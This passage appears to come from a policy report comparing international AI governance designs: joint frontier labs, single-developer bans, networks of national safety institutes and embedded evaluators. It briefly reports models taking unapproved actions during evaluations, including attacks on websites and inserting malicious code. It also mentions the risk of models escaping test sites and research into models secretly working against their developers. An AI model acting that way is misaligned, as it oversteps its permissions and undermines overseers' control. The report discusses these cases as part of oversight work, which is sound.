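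A Canadian researcher could also take part without moving, if their university joined one of the open programmes and kept paying them. Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme, already works like this. Countries outside the EU can become associated with it by paying into its budget, which lets their institutions join European projects. Canada contributed €99.3 million, and Britain and Switzerland also take part. Association gives researchers colleagues and funding abroad, but no right to enter another country. Horizon's rules were also not written for handling the weights of a frontier model.

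Staff working on the most sensitive models would need vetting and would probably have to move to the secure site. A Canadian would have a fairly strong claim to such a post if Canada were a full member. The Centre wants to recruit from around the world, but it does not say whether an American or Indian scientist could work on these models when their own governments could not have them. A strict nationality rule would repeat EuroHPC's mistake.

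### Programmes with money

The European Commission launched the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE) as a pilot in November 2025. RAISE is a "virtual institute" that coordinates computing, data, people and research funding across the EU. The pilot has €107 million from Horizon Europe, including €75 million for research and doctoral networks to train scientists and attract them to Europe, according to StartupCafe's *UE lansează RAISE, un „institut virtual” de inteligență artificială*. Another €600 million from Horizon Europe will pay for time on future AI "gigafactories", which are very large computing centres. The Commission hopes to expand RAISE in the EU budget for 2028 to 2034.

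RAISE supports scientists who use AI, and some frontier research, but it is not a laboratory with a common staff and its own AI model. In October 2026 it began to collect pledges of computing, software and access to models from companies and foundations (The Brussels Times, *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research*). Mistral, a French AI company, and CERN said they would develop a large physics model together. Google offered up to 200 researchers access to its scientific models and $3 million in computing credits, or $15,000 each (The News International, *Google DeepMind, Google Cloud grant European researchers access to frontier AI models*). Google's offer is useful for research in biology or weather forecasting, but it does not reduce Europe's dependence on American suppliers.

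Much more public money is available for the gigafactories. The National's *'Don't be a spectator'* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Commission invited bids to build up to seven, with €10 billion in public funding. They would give European companies somewhere to train advanced models but would not require them to train one together. On 30 November von der Leyen said that the project must avoid more delays.

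Governments are also still funding national champions. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* reports that Canada will invest $1.6 billion in Cohere, a Canadian AI company, which is more than any sum Canada has announced for a shared laboratory.

### Agreements and announcements

The European Future AI Lab is the closest thing to the proposed partnership. European countries have agreed to set up this public-private laboratory to work on frontier models, with more than €1 billion to start, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. They expect it to open in the second quarter of 2027. The agreement shows that several governments will agree to a joint frontier laboratory, which was not obvious when the Centre published its design. But the initial funding is only about a thirtieth of what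 the Centre thought necessary for three years. It may be enough to recruit a good team and test new methods, but the members would have to add much more to compete with the leading companies.

Cooperation beyond Europe has produced less. In February 2026, Canada and Germany signed a declaration of intent and launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance to work on secure computing, research and talent, according to Global News' *Canada-Germany AI declaration signals further drift away from U.S*. They announced no budget for a joint model. The same month, the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* proposed a larger group in which the EU would share the cost of frontier research with countries such as Australia, Britain, India, Japan and South Korea. The proposal followed a speech at Davos in which Canadian prime minister Mark Carney urged middle powers to work together. At a meeting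 in Ottawa in June, one policy adviser said the speech had led to little meaningful action, BetaKit reported in *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*.

Governments have found it easier to agree on safety. Britain and Canada renewed their AI security partnership in October and said they would explore staff exchanges. In November, Canada, France, several other countries, and companies including OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary declaration on information sharing and early warnings which, like the partnership, doesn't commit anyone to build a model.

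### Another competitor in the race

Many people who worry about AI safety would object to this plan even if it worked. American and Chinese developers already compete to release more capable models, and a well-funded third group could make them all move faster. It would also create another set of model weights that someone could steal. If the leading developers wanted to slow down together, they would have one more party to persuade.

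Abecassis and colleagues reply that a partnership could start a race to the top. Many researchers dislike the secrecy and haste of the leading companies, so a responsible public laboratory could attract them, and the companies might have to improve their practices to keep staff. The members would not depend on short-term profits, so they could concentrate on making models trustworthy. The Centre adds that a laboratory with high standards of openness could put commercial pressure on its rivals to be as open.

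This is possible, but there is no evidence yet that a public laboratory would have such influence, and its members would have their own reasons to hurry. The blueprint promises them economic advantages and stronger militaries, and warns that latecomers risk lasting weakness. A finance minister who approved billions of euros on those grounds would be unlikely to welcome a six-month delay for safety tests. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, who contributed to the blueprint, concede that a partnership would not favour safety "by default". They claim only that its members, unlike customers, would have a say in how the model was trained and tested.

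European policy already contains this tension. In a September 2026 speech, von der Leyen called for both slower development of frontier AI and more European computing power and AI capabilities, according to Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026). The two aims are compatible if Europe is trying to catch up while the leaders slow down, but American and Chinese officials may not see it that way.

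How much the laboratory added to the race would depend largely on how close it came to the frontier. A laboratory that stayed a year behind would put little pressure on the leaders, but it would also give its members less protection when they lost access to the best models. The Centre proposes that members agree in advance on capability levels that trigger stricter oversight and security, which would help whether the laboratory was at the frontier or behind it. Members could also commit to pausing training at one of those levels, which would be much easier to accept before they had a successful model to lose.

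## A joint project with sole rights to build the most capable systems

A frontier laboratory shared by mid-sized economies would add a competitor to the AI race. Under several other proposals, governments would instead merge the leading efforts into one international project and stop everyone else from training equally capable models. Some of these proposals would open the project to every country, including China, while others would have the United States lead a small group of allies.

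### The case for a single developer

Companies that compete closely can't easily slow down, because rivals may overtake a company that spends an extra six months testing a model. A project without rivals could take that time. William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, considers this one of the two main benefits of a joint project, along with a lower risk that the leading country becomes a dictatorship. In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), he argues that even pauses of a few months could be hugely valuable once AI systems begin to speed up their own development.

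A merger would also bring scarce experts together. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, points out that the best security engineer and the best safety researcher each work for one company today, which may not be the company with the most capable model. He wants both of them working on the system that matters most.

The effect on security is less clear. There would be fewer sites to protect, but a thief who got into the right one would steal the most capable model in the world. MacAskill also concedes that a multinational project could be harder to secure than a purely American one.

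The project could pause only for as long as its lead lasted. If the best outsider were a year behind, a pause of much more than a year would lose the project its lead, and a theft could shorten that time. Brundage accepts this limit. A single developer therefore needs either a very large lead or an effective ban on outside development.

### A project open to every country

The strictest version would ban the development of advanced AI everywhere except in one secure facility. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed this in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a system that could do most of the work humans do. Hausenloy and his colleagues thought that testing such a system after training would be too late, because it might become dangerous during training, so staff would have to watch the whole process and be able to stop it.

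Everywhere else, the consortium's members would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations. That limit was low even in 2023, and would have let companies keep building models like GPT-3 but not like GPT-4. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or 20 times the limit, and that of GPT-3 at less than a third of the limit.

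Inside the facility, researchers would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and try to build equivalents that they could prove safe. They would move on to more capable systems only if they succeeded, and would otherwise stop and wait for a breakthrough. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that there is little evidence yet for these safer designs. Members would get some early benefits from narrow scientific tools, such as successors to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. They would get the much larger economic gains only after researchers had proved the systems safe, and governments might not uphold a ban for long without those gains.

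The facility would be in a neutral place, such as Singapore, which has good relations with both Washington and Beijing. Scientists from any member country could apply, and the consortium would weigh their expertise, conflicts of interest, security checks and the balance of nationalities. But joining the ban wouldn't entitle a country to a place in the most sensitive research. Those accepted would have their private lives monitored, see only their own part of the work and risk prison for leaks. They also couldn't join a similar project afterwards, and since every similar project would be illegal anyway, a scientist who left would have to give up frontier research.

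Hausenloy and colleagues leave the testing mainly to the consortium's own researchers. They say a separate auditing body could complement it but don't design one. This is a serious gap, because there would be no rival laboratory to notice a mistake.

The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, would put a joint laboratory inside a broader treaty. Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, suggest rules that depend on how dangerous a system is. Low-risk AI would need no international regulation. Companies could build riskier systems under licence, to common safety standards. Only the joint laboratory could build and run very high-risk systems, and nobody could build those that posed an extreme risk to humanity until adequate safeguards existed.

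CIGI's treaty would also create a political council, a scientific commission, a way to settle disputes and an agency to set standards and monitor compliance. The agency could presumably check the laboratory's models as well as those of companies. A core group of countries could start the system, but Cass-Beggs and colleagues want it to apply to all countries eventually, so scientists from most countries would have some claim to work at the laboratory. *A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025) later addressed the laboratory's design.

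Brundage's "CERN for AI" would start without a ban, as a civilian project that companies and countries joined gradually until it became the leading developer. Members would first build chips and data centres secure against the most capable states, then work together on safety and agree on a plan for building systems far more intelligent than people. They would pool their computing power and algorithms to build those systems only in the third stage, and would finally share the benefits around the world. Brundage puts security first because thieves would probably steal any capabilities the project developed without it. But the companies would keep improving their own models during the first two stages, so the plan would provide time to pause only after the merger was well under way.

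One company might begin by committing 1% of its computing power. If a second company matched it, the first might go to 3%, and so on, so that nobody took a large risk at once. Members could also make pledges that take effect only once enough others have joined. He wants the United States involved early, ideally as leader, along with the other Five Eyes countries, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, and some form of partnership with the EU. He hopes every country will eventually join.

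Brundage has not decided whether the project should be a government agency, a non-profit or an international organisation. It might only be an umbrella organisation for its members, in which case most staff would probably stay on company payrolls. His plan involves more people in testing than the other proposals do. Companies would attack each other's models to find weaknesses, and outside scientists would study the most capable ones on site or through special remote access. An Indian academic could therefore examine a frontier model without joining the staff or receiving the model's weights.

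### What happened to Intelsat

MacAskill bases his model on Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, which built the first global system of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) covers the organization's history. Forethought is promoting the model, so its account focuses on what went well.

In 1961 President Kennedy wanted a quick victory over the Soviet Union in space, and the United States was ahead in communications satellites. His government also wanted to stop AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, from building a private network that would mostly serve rich countries. In 1962 Congress set up COMSAT, a private company with some directors appointed by the president, to build a global system with other countries. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries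 founded Intelsat in 1964.

Intelsat's members invested capital and paid for the service in return for a share of the profits and free access to the technical information and inventions. Each member's share of the votes depended on how much it used the system. This gave the United States a majority at first, but important decisions also needed some allied votes. COMSAT managed the system and hired other companies to develop the technology. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every inhabited continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the Moon landing.

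The allies had accepted these terms because they were temporary. Negotiations for a permanent agreement began in 1969, and the agreement took effect in 1973. It capped the American vote at 40%, moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself by 1979 and made it easier for members to set up separate systems. National satellites began to compete with Intelsat in the 1970s and regional ones in the 1980s. Fibre-optic cables then took much of its telephone traffic. Rich countries lost interest, the Cold War reason for the project disappeared, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

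The United States later gave up some of its control by agreement, which is the most encouraging part of this history for an AI project. But American negotiators had expected their technical lead to shrink, so they had little to lose by promising to renegotiate. As Forethought acknowledges, a government that expected its lead in AI to grow would have less reason to make the same promise.

Intelsat lost its monopoly mainly to its own members. The rival Soviet system, Intersputnik, stayed small, while the countries inside Intelsat learned to build satellites and wanted their own. An AI project would face the same problem with the members that had the best engineers. It would also find it harder to separate civilian from military work, because the same model weights could serve a hospital and an army. The separation was easier for Intelsat because armed forces ran their own satellites, and American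 arms-export rules made it difficult for Intelsat to obtain technical information from them.

### MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI"

MacAskill calls his plan a work in progress and doesn't intend to pursue it further for now. He expects many of the details to be wrong, but thinks a concrete draft is easier to criticise than a general idea.

The founding members would be the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The Five Eyes already share secrets, and the other four are essential to making advanced chips. Taiwan makes the most advanced chips, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to improve the chances that China will join later. Other countries could buy shares and become ordinary members with votes. Large companies could invest without getting a vote.

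The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop its models. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt, which should put the project far enough ahead to slow down later. The larger runs would also bring AGI closer. MacAskill accepts this in exchange for more control over how people build it. If the ban on outside development then failed, the project would have sped up the race to AGI without gaining the time to pause.

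Members would need the project's approval to train any model using more than 10²⁷ operations, and would have to let the project verify that the model could not do much to automate AI research. The ban is therefore closer to a licensing system, and the project could change the limit. A company without a contract or a licence would have to stop training its largest models, and its government would have to enforce this.

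Countries that stayed out could still be "in good standing" if they accepted the limit and didn't attack members. They would get access to some of the project's models, trade in AI products and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. They would also share 10% of the equity, half of it divided equally between countries and half by population. Non-members that didn't meet these conditions would lose AI-related trade.

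Suppose the project distributed $100 billion in profits, of which 150 qualifying countries shared $10 billion. Each would get about $33 million from the half divided equally, and a country with 2% of the group's population would get another $100 million from the half divided by population. That is a good return for a government that had no prospect of training a frontier model. If China had a fifth of the group's population, it would receive a little over $1 billion, which is very little for giving up an independent frontier industry. China would care much more about the promise on sovereignty, if it believed that promise.

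Washington would also need a reason to share control. MacAskill says allies could bring money and talent and help secure the supply of chips. They could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment, close their markets or forbid their citizens to work on American AI projects. He admits that many of these threats look unlikely now, but thinks governments might act very differently if they believed AGI was close and feared losing all their power to whoever built it first.

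### An allied partnership without a formal ban

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes a partnership between the US government, its democratic allies and the leading AI and chip companies. His closest precedent is the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with allies that joined at three levels. Those that paid more got more of the technology and more chances to win contracts. Belfield notes that the F-35 is also notorious for delays and cost overruns.

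The partnership would start with a pilot in which governments commit to buying the next generation of AI chips, build a cluster and train one frontier model, with careful testing throughout. If that went well, they would pay for a larger cluster, and then another. Chipmakers could eventually sell their best chips to the partnership first, or only to it, while approved users in member countries would get the previous generation. Private companies could still legally train frontier models, but they would struggle to get the chips. This would have much the same effect as a ban, but governments would not need to pass a law that companies could challenge in court.

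Belfield expects the United States to make the decisions after consulting its allies, who could complain or withdraw. The computers would be in the United States, and American security agencies would protect them. Members would use the finished model remotely, or approved organisations in each country would run copies of it.

### Who would work there

The terms for staff would differ widely between these projects. The entries marked "probably" are inferences from each design.

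| Project | Which nationals could work there | Who would employ them | Who would evaluate the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multinational AGI Consortium | Vetted scientists from member countries | Probably the consortium | Mainly its own researchers |
| CIGI's joint laboratory | Probably nationals of countries in the treaty | Probably the laboratory | Probably its own staff, with checks by a separate agency |
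| Brundage's "CERN for AI" | Staff of participating companies and countries, plus outside scientists | Probably their existing employers | Other companies, outside scientists and the project |
| "Intelsat for AGI" | Probably those the contracted companies could hire and clear | Probably the contracted companies | MacAskill requires testing but names no evaluator |
| Allied partnership | Probably cleared citizens of the United States and its allies | Probably the companies and member governments | Independent evaluators, with an international agency overseeing the project |

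In both US-led projects, a foreign scientist's position would depend heavily on American law. A Dutch engineer working in California for the company that won MacAskill's contract would need an American visa, even though the Netherlands had votes in the project. An order like the one the Commerce Department issued in June 2026 could also cut her off from the model she was helping to build.

The allied partnership would have a similar problem with security. Belfield wants it to recruit British and Canadian talent, but he says that many government facilities require staff to be citizens, or even to have been born in the country. Staff would have to report their finances and ask permission before going to conferences abroad. Such rules would drive some people away, and the partnership would have to relax the citizenship rule to hire allied scientists.

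### Concentrated power and slow decisions

Whoever controlled the only project allowed to build the most capable AI could become extremely powerful. MacAskill lists this among his main doubts about his own plan, and thinks well-regulated private companies might be safer in this respect. To reduce this risk, he proposes that the United States share control. It would hold a majority of the votes, but major decisions would also need allied support, and technical controls would make it harder for the host country to seize the system. He would also forbid the project from building an AI loyal to any one country or person.

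Brundage wants to bring the computers and researchers together in one project but spread the power to decide what the project does with its computers and staff. The most important decisions would need approval from many parties, much as American states must ratify changes to the US constitution. Randomly chosen members of the public could make some of the other decisions, because they would have no company or government to favour.

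Belfield replies that power is already concentrated. He counts four or five technology giants at the frontier and expects rising costs to exclude more competitors. That is a fair point about the present, but going from four developers to one would still leave customers with no alternative and regulators with no other developer for comparison. Allied countries in the project would also have weak protection, since they could leave but couldn't take the computers with them. During the Second World War, Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme. Belfield recalls that the United States gave them no part in its decisions and denied them access to the bomb afterwards.

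A project that avoided this by giving many countries a say might be too slow. Brundage answers "It could be!" to the question of whether his project would become a huge, ineffective bureaucracy. He would leave to private companies whatever they do better and decide in advance how to close the project if it failed. MacAskill would let the United States settle routine matters alone, and Belfield would release money in stages. These precautions are sensible, but Brundage's use of private companies and MacAskill's rule for routine matters make the project faster by leaving more power with the companies or the United States.

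Sole rights would also limit safety research. If the project chose the wrong approach, nobody else could try another on models of the same size. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that central control could slow safety research, and suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. This would restore some of the variety, but it would also bring back some of the extra sites to guard.

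### Whether anyone could enforce the ban

All the plans for a ban depend on chips, because large training runs need many advanced chips and a great deal of electricity, and a few companies control the supply of the chips and the machines that make them. Hausenloy and colleagues propose ordering cloud companies to block runs above the limit and having signatories check on each other. Over time, members would also track chips and refuse to sell them to countries that stayed out or cheated.

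This would probably catch a very large training run, at least for a while, but detection would get harder as algorithms improve. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability tenfold every two years, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations today would take 10²⁵ in four years, or half what GPT-4 took. By Belfield's estimates, inspectors would then have to watch for clusters of around 10,000 advanced chips instead of 100,000 or more. Lowering the legal limit, as Hausenloy and colleagues propose, would keep the rule up to date but apply it to many more companies and universities.

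Brundage replies that a project with far more chips and better researchers would stay ahead of any small group that broke the rules. That lead would keep the project from being overtaken, but it wouldn't protect against a capability that is dangerous however far ahead the project is, such as helping someone make a new biological weapon. He concedes that some capabilities are probably like this and relies on other defences against them, including physical protection against disease.

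Punishing a country that broke the ban is a separate problem. Members could stop selling chips to a small country, but that would hurt China less because it is building its own chip industry. If the United States broke the ban, the other members would be trying to punish the country that held most of the votes in MacAskill's project, or all the computers in Belfield's. Hausenloy and colleagues deliberately set aside the politics and legal details of enforcement. Some campaigners would keep the ban and drop the joint laboratory, but that would leave the same enforcement problem.

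### China and the talks of September 2026

A ban without China would not cover the most important competitor. Belfield would exclude China because he thinks the risk of espionage is too high. He hopes to reassure Beijing by sharing some test results and allowing inspections to show there was no secret training run. He also expects China to see the partnership as a threat, since the plan depends on keeping the best chips away from it. China could respond by giving in, negotiating, or trying to stop the project by sabotage or force.

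MacAskill would invite China to join, but not as a founding member, because he assumes Washington would refuse. Brundage thinks the project can't put off the question of China for long, and sees a serious chance that both countries will take part if the security work goes well. Goldstein and Salib (2025) go furthest. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, they argue that the two governments should jointly back the best AI laboratory in the world. That would remove the main reason to race, but it would require each government to trust the other with the technology it most wants to keep to itself.

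The two governments have at least begun to talk. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. China's statement a day later called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

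Such a channel could help each side find out whether an alarming event was an accident or an attack. Officials who use it might also learn how to verify claims about each other's systems, which any joint project would need. But the channel falls far short of a shared laboratory, and neither government has offered to limit its own training. Four days after the announcement, Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). The same day, he signed a voluntary accord with six American technology companies that left each in charge of its own models. China's proposal in October to control exports of model weights also suggests that it wants to keep its best systems at home.

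A US-led project is more feasible than a global one because it could start without China's consent. It would still need the US government to treat its allies as partners, but the June order on Anthropic's models at first made no exception even for the Five Eyes countries.

Belfield's pilot is probably the most realistic place to begin. A few governments could buy chips together and train one model without a ban, a new world organisation or an agreement with China. But companies would keep running their own frontier projects, so the pilot would have to compete with them and could not pause for long without falling behind.

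## Linked national institutes instead of one laboratory

Governments can test AI together without a common budget, a common model or a host country for the computers, all of which even Belfield's pilot would need. Each national institute can examine the models it has access to and share its methods with the others, while the weights stay with the company that trained each model.

Linked national institutes can share tests without sharing model weights. Suppose British evaluators develop a test of whether a model can break into a company's network. They send it to teams in Seoul and Ottawa, who run it on the models they can use and send back the scores. A leaked test is easier to recover from than stolen weights, because the British can write another test but nobody can disable the weights. The Korean and Canadian teams can also continue their work during a dispute between the British and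 American governments, whereas a central laboratory in a dispute with its host country might lose its computers.

The institutes also exist already, whereas people who call for a "CERN for AI" don't agree on what it would do. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) finds that people use the phrase for five different concepts. *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) counts the institutes' network among the most concrete results of the international AI summits. Finlay, who runs the non-profit Partnership on AI, wants to link the institutes with the UN's scientific panel on AI so that more countries help decide what to measure.

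Institutes with no model of their own are also more independent, because they have less to lose from announcing that a model is too dangerous to use. A body that has spent billions training the model will find that hard to do.

### The network and its members

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science after a meeting in San Diego in late 2025. The AI Security Institute lists ten members, not including China: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

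In the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement*, the founders agreed to work together on research, testing and guidance, and to help countries at every stage of development share in AI's benefits. They also agreed to share the most relevant research results "as appropriate", which lets each institute decide what to hold back.

The network has no laboratory and seems to have no common budget. The more than $11 million that NIST announced at the network's launch was for research on synthetic content, such as AI-generated images. Members pay for their own staff, so they can contribute very different amounts. Britain's institute spends about £66 million a year, according to Reporter.gr's *«Μπλόκο» σε OpenAI και Anthropic πριν δώσουν νέα μοντέλα AI στη Βρετανία*, several times as much as its American counterpart, CAISI.

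*Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, from the think tank IAPS, proposed a secretariat with a small permanent staff and three classes of membership. Countries with established institutes would make the decisions. Countries just starting out would join working groups and use some of the shared resources, and companies, universities and other states could advise on particular projects. The members have settled for a lighter arrangement. Britain acts as Network Coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. This costs little, but it makes the network depend heavily on one government's interest and money.

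The United States helped to found the network and hosted its first meeting. The Trump administration has since dropped the word "safety" from the names of its own institute and a NIST consortium of about 280 companies, universities and other organisations (FedScoop, *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*). The network's new name fits this change. The United States is still a member, even though President Trump dismisses worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme" (Business Standard, *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*). His officials probably object much less to a group that only works out how to measure AI than to one that writes rules.

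### Joint tests

The members have run at least three joint testing exercises.

| Exercise | Who ran it | What they tested | What they learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | The American, British and Singaporean institutes | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on academic knowledge, several languages, and whether it invented claims about a text in front of it | Small differences in method can change the results |
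| February 2025 | Singapore led, with eight other members | Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, with over 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages and five areas, including privacy, crime and resistance to jailbreaks | Safeguards worked better in some languages than others, and automated graders were not equally reliable everywhere |
| Later in 2025 | Singapore led on fraud and data leaks, Britain on cybersecurity | AI agents, which can take actions such as running code, on tasks from public benchmarks | Mostly how to design such tests, since members did not set out to rank the models |

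Institutes need to agree on the number of attempts, the time limit and the tools an agent is allowed before they can compare their test results. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of completing a hacking task on each attempt. An institute that allows one attempt will report a 20% success rate, while one that allows ten attempts and counts any success will report about 89%, if the attempts are independent. A minister who saw only one of these figures might reach the wrong conclusion about the danger.

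Linked institutes are particularly well suited to testing AI models in many languages. The second exercise covered ten, including English, Mandarin, Kiswahili, Telugu, Farsi and Korean. A literal translation of an English prompt about bank fraud may make little sense where people pay by mobile phone, so the testers needed people who knew the country as well as the language. Human reviewers also had to check the AI model that graded the answers, because it could misclassify a refusal. One laboratory could hire speakers of all ten languages, but its staff would probably know less about how people in each country use the models.

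The members have started to turn these lessons into common practice. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* lists agreed practices for automated evaluations and questions that are still open. In 2026 the members met again in Seoul, alongside a machine-learning conference, to discuss the science of evaluation with companies and civil society groups.

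The exercises so far show that institutes can agree on methods. They provide little evidence on whether ten governments could examine a dangerous unreleased model together, because the first two used models whose weights anyone could download and the third relied on public tasks. The published reports on the second and third exercises also name participants from every member except the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

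### How information and staff move

The American and British institutes have worked together more closely. In a memorandum of April 2024, the two governments agreed to develop a common approach to testing, share information about the capabilities and risks of models, and run at least one joint test on a publicly available model. They also said they would explore staff exchanges. By the end of that year, the institutes had jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. Each institute used its own experts and tests, and they published the results together.

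This is the best evidence that linked institutes can work with unreleased models. It was possible because both companies had chosen to give both institutes access. The memorandum gave neither institute a right to a model, and nothing in it stopped the White House from asking developers in September 2026 to withhold new models from Britain. The Office of the National Cyber Director made the request, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. An American official explained that the developers were "American companies" and that Washington had treated every new frontier model this way.

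That explanation is hard to reconcile with the British institute's recent record. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told Parliament in a letter that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. But ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* describes Mythos 5.1 as the first Anthropic model the institute had been unable to test before release. British officials saw a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies.

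A close link between institutes could have reduced the harm. Britain could have sent its tests to CAISI, asked American staff to run them on Mythos 5.1, and received the scores without the model leaving the United States. But Britain would have had to show CAISI its private test questions and trust it to report bad results about an American product. CAISI would also have needed enough staff to do the work, which is doubtful on its budget. A seconded British evaluator could have helped with both problems if the Americans had given her access to the model.

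Whether an institute can take such a person depends on rules written for ordinary civil servants. AISI has told applicants that it may be able to hire people of any nationality, but it runs background checks and prefers candidates who can get a counter-terrorism clearance. British vetting officers normally want three years of UK residence for that clearance and five for the next level. An American who has lived in London for several years could therefore qualify more easily than a Korean secondee who arrived last month, even though the Korean's own government might already trust him with secrets. CAISI would usually have to take foreigners as NIST associates, the group whose stays NIST's managers tried to limit in early 2026.

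Governments could solve part of this by recognising each other's clearances, as close allies sometimes do in defence work. This would help the Five Eyes countries most. Kenya, whose institute could contribute a great deal to tests in African languages, would probably wait much longer for recognition.

National institutes are also loyal to their own countries. If British evaluators found that a model could exploit an unknown flaw in widely used software, Britain's intelligence agencies might want to keep the flaw secret and use it themselves. The staff of an international body would at least have a formal duty to all its members. Every institute that tests a powerful agent also has to contain it. In August 2026 AISI announced that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unapproved actions during evaluations, including attacks on websites and attempts to insert malicious code. If ten centres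 test a model, it might escape from any of them, though a secure test site is much cheaper to build than a laboratory that has to guard frontier weights for years.

### Outsiders inside the companies

A network of institutes can study only what developers show it. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to admitting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with about the same access as an employee. They would watch models during training, follow release decisions and talk to staff. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this commitment.

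Six days later, Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, will lead the work. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody had yet set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

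Publication soon became the main dispute. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish their key findings "without editorial control", but Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control as late as 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded in one company from working in another at the same time. Anthropic replied that it let evaluators it already knew decide what to publish but kept the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information.

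On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates frontier models. It was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and was in early talks with others.

OpenAI moved more cautiously. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September the company published principles for outside assessors, which included giving OpenAI time to fix problems before publication. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR and three other organisations.

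| Assessor | What it will examine at OpenAI | Known limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
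| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results on internal-only models |

The assessors can see things that ordinary testers never do. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. But the assessors have much less access than employees. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and only two seem able to talk to employees. Apollo's staff may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

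Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this affects its conclusions. OpenAI can remove evidence from a report because it is confidential, but not just because it is embarrassing. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but notes that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three former OpenAI safety researchers, whom thezvi describes as recently fired, said the terms would make it easy for the company to hide what it wanted.

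Even so, outsiders with good access have already given the public findings it would not otherwise have had. Earlier in the year, before the embedded programme began, Anthropic let METR review internal data and interview its researchers. METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic removed a lot from the report. One of its founders, Sam McCandlish, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the missing details could show rivals how to go faster, which may be right but which the public cannot verify.

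#### Whether foreigners can do this work

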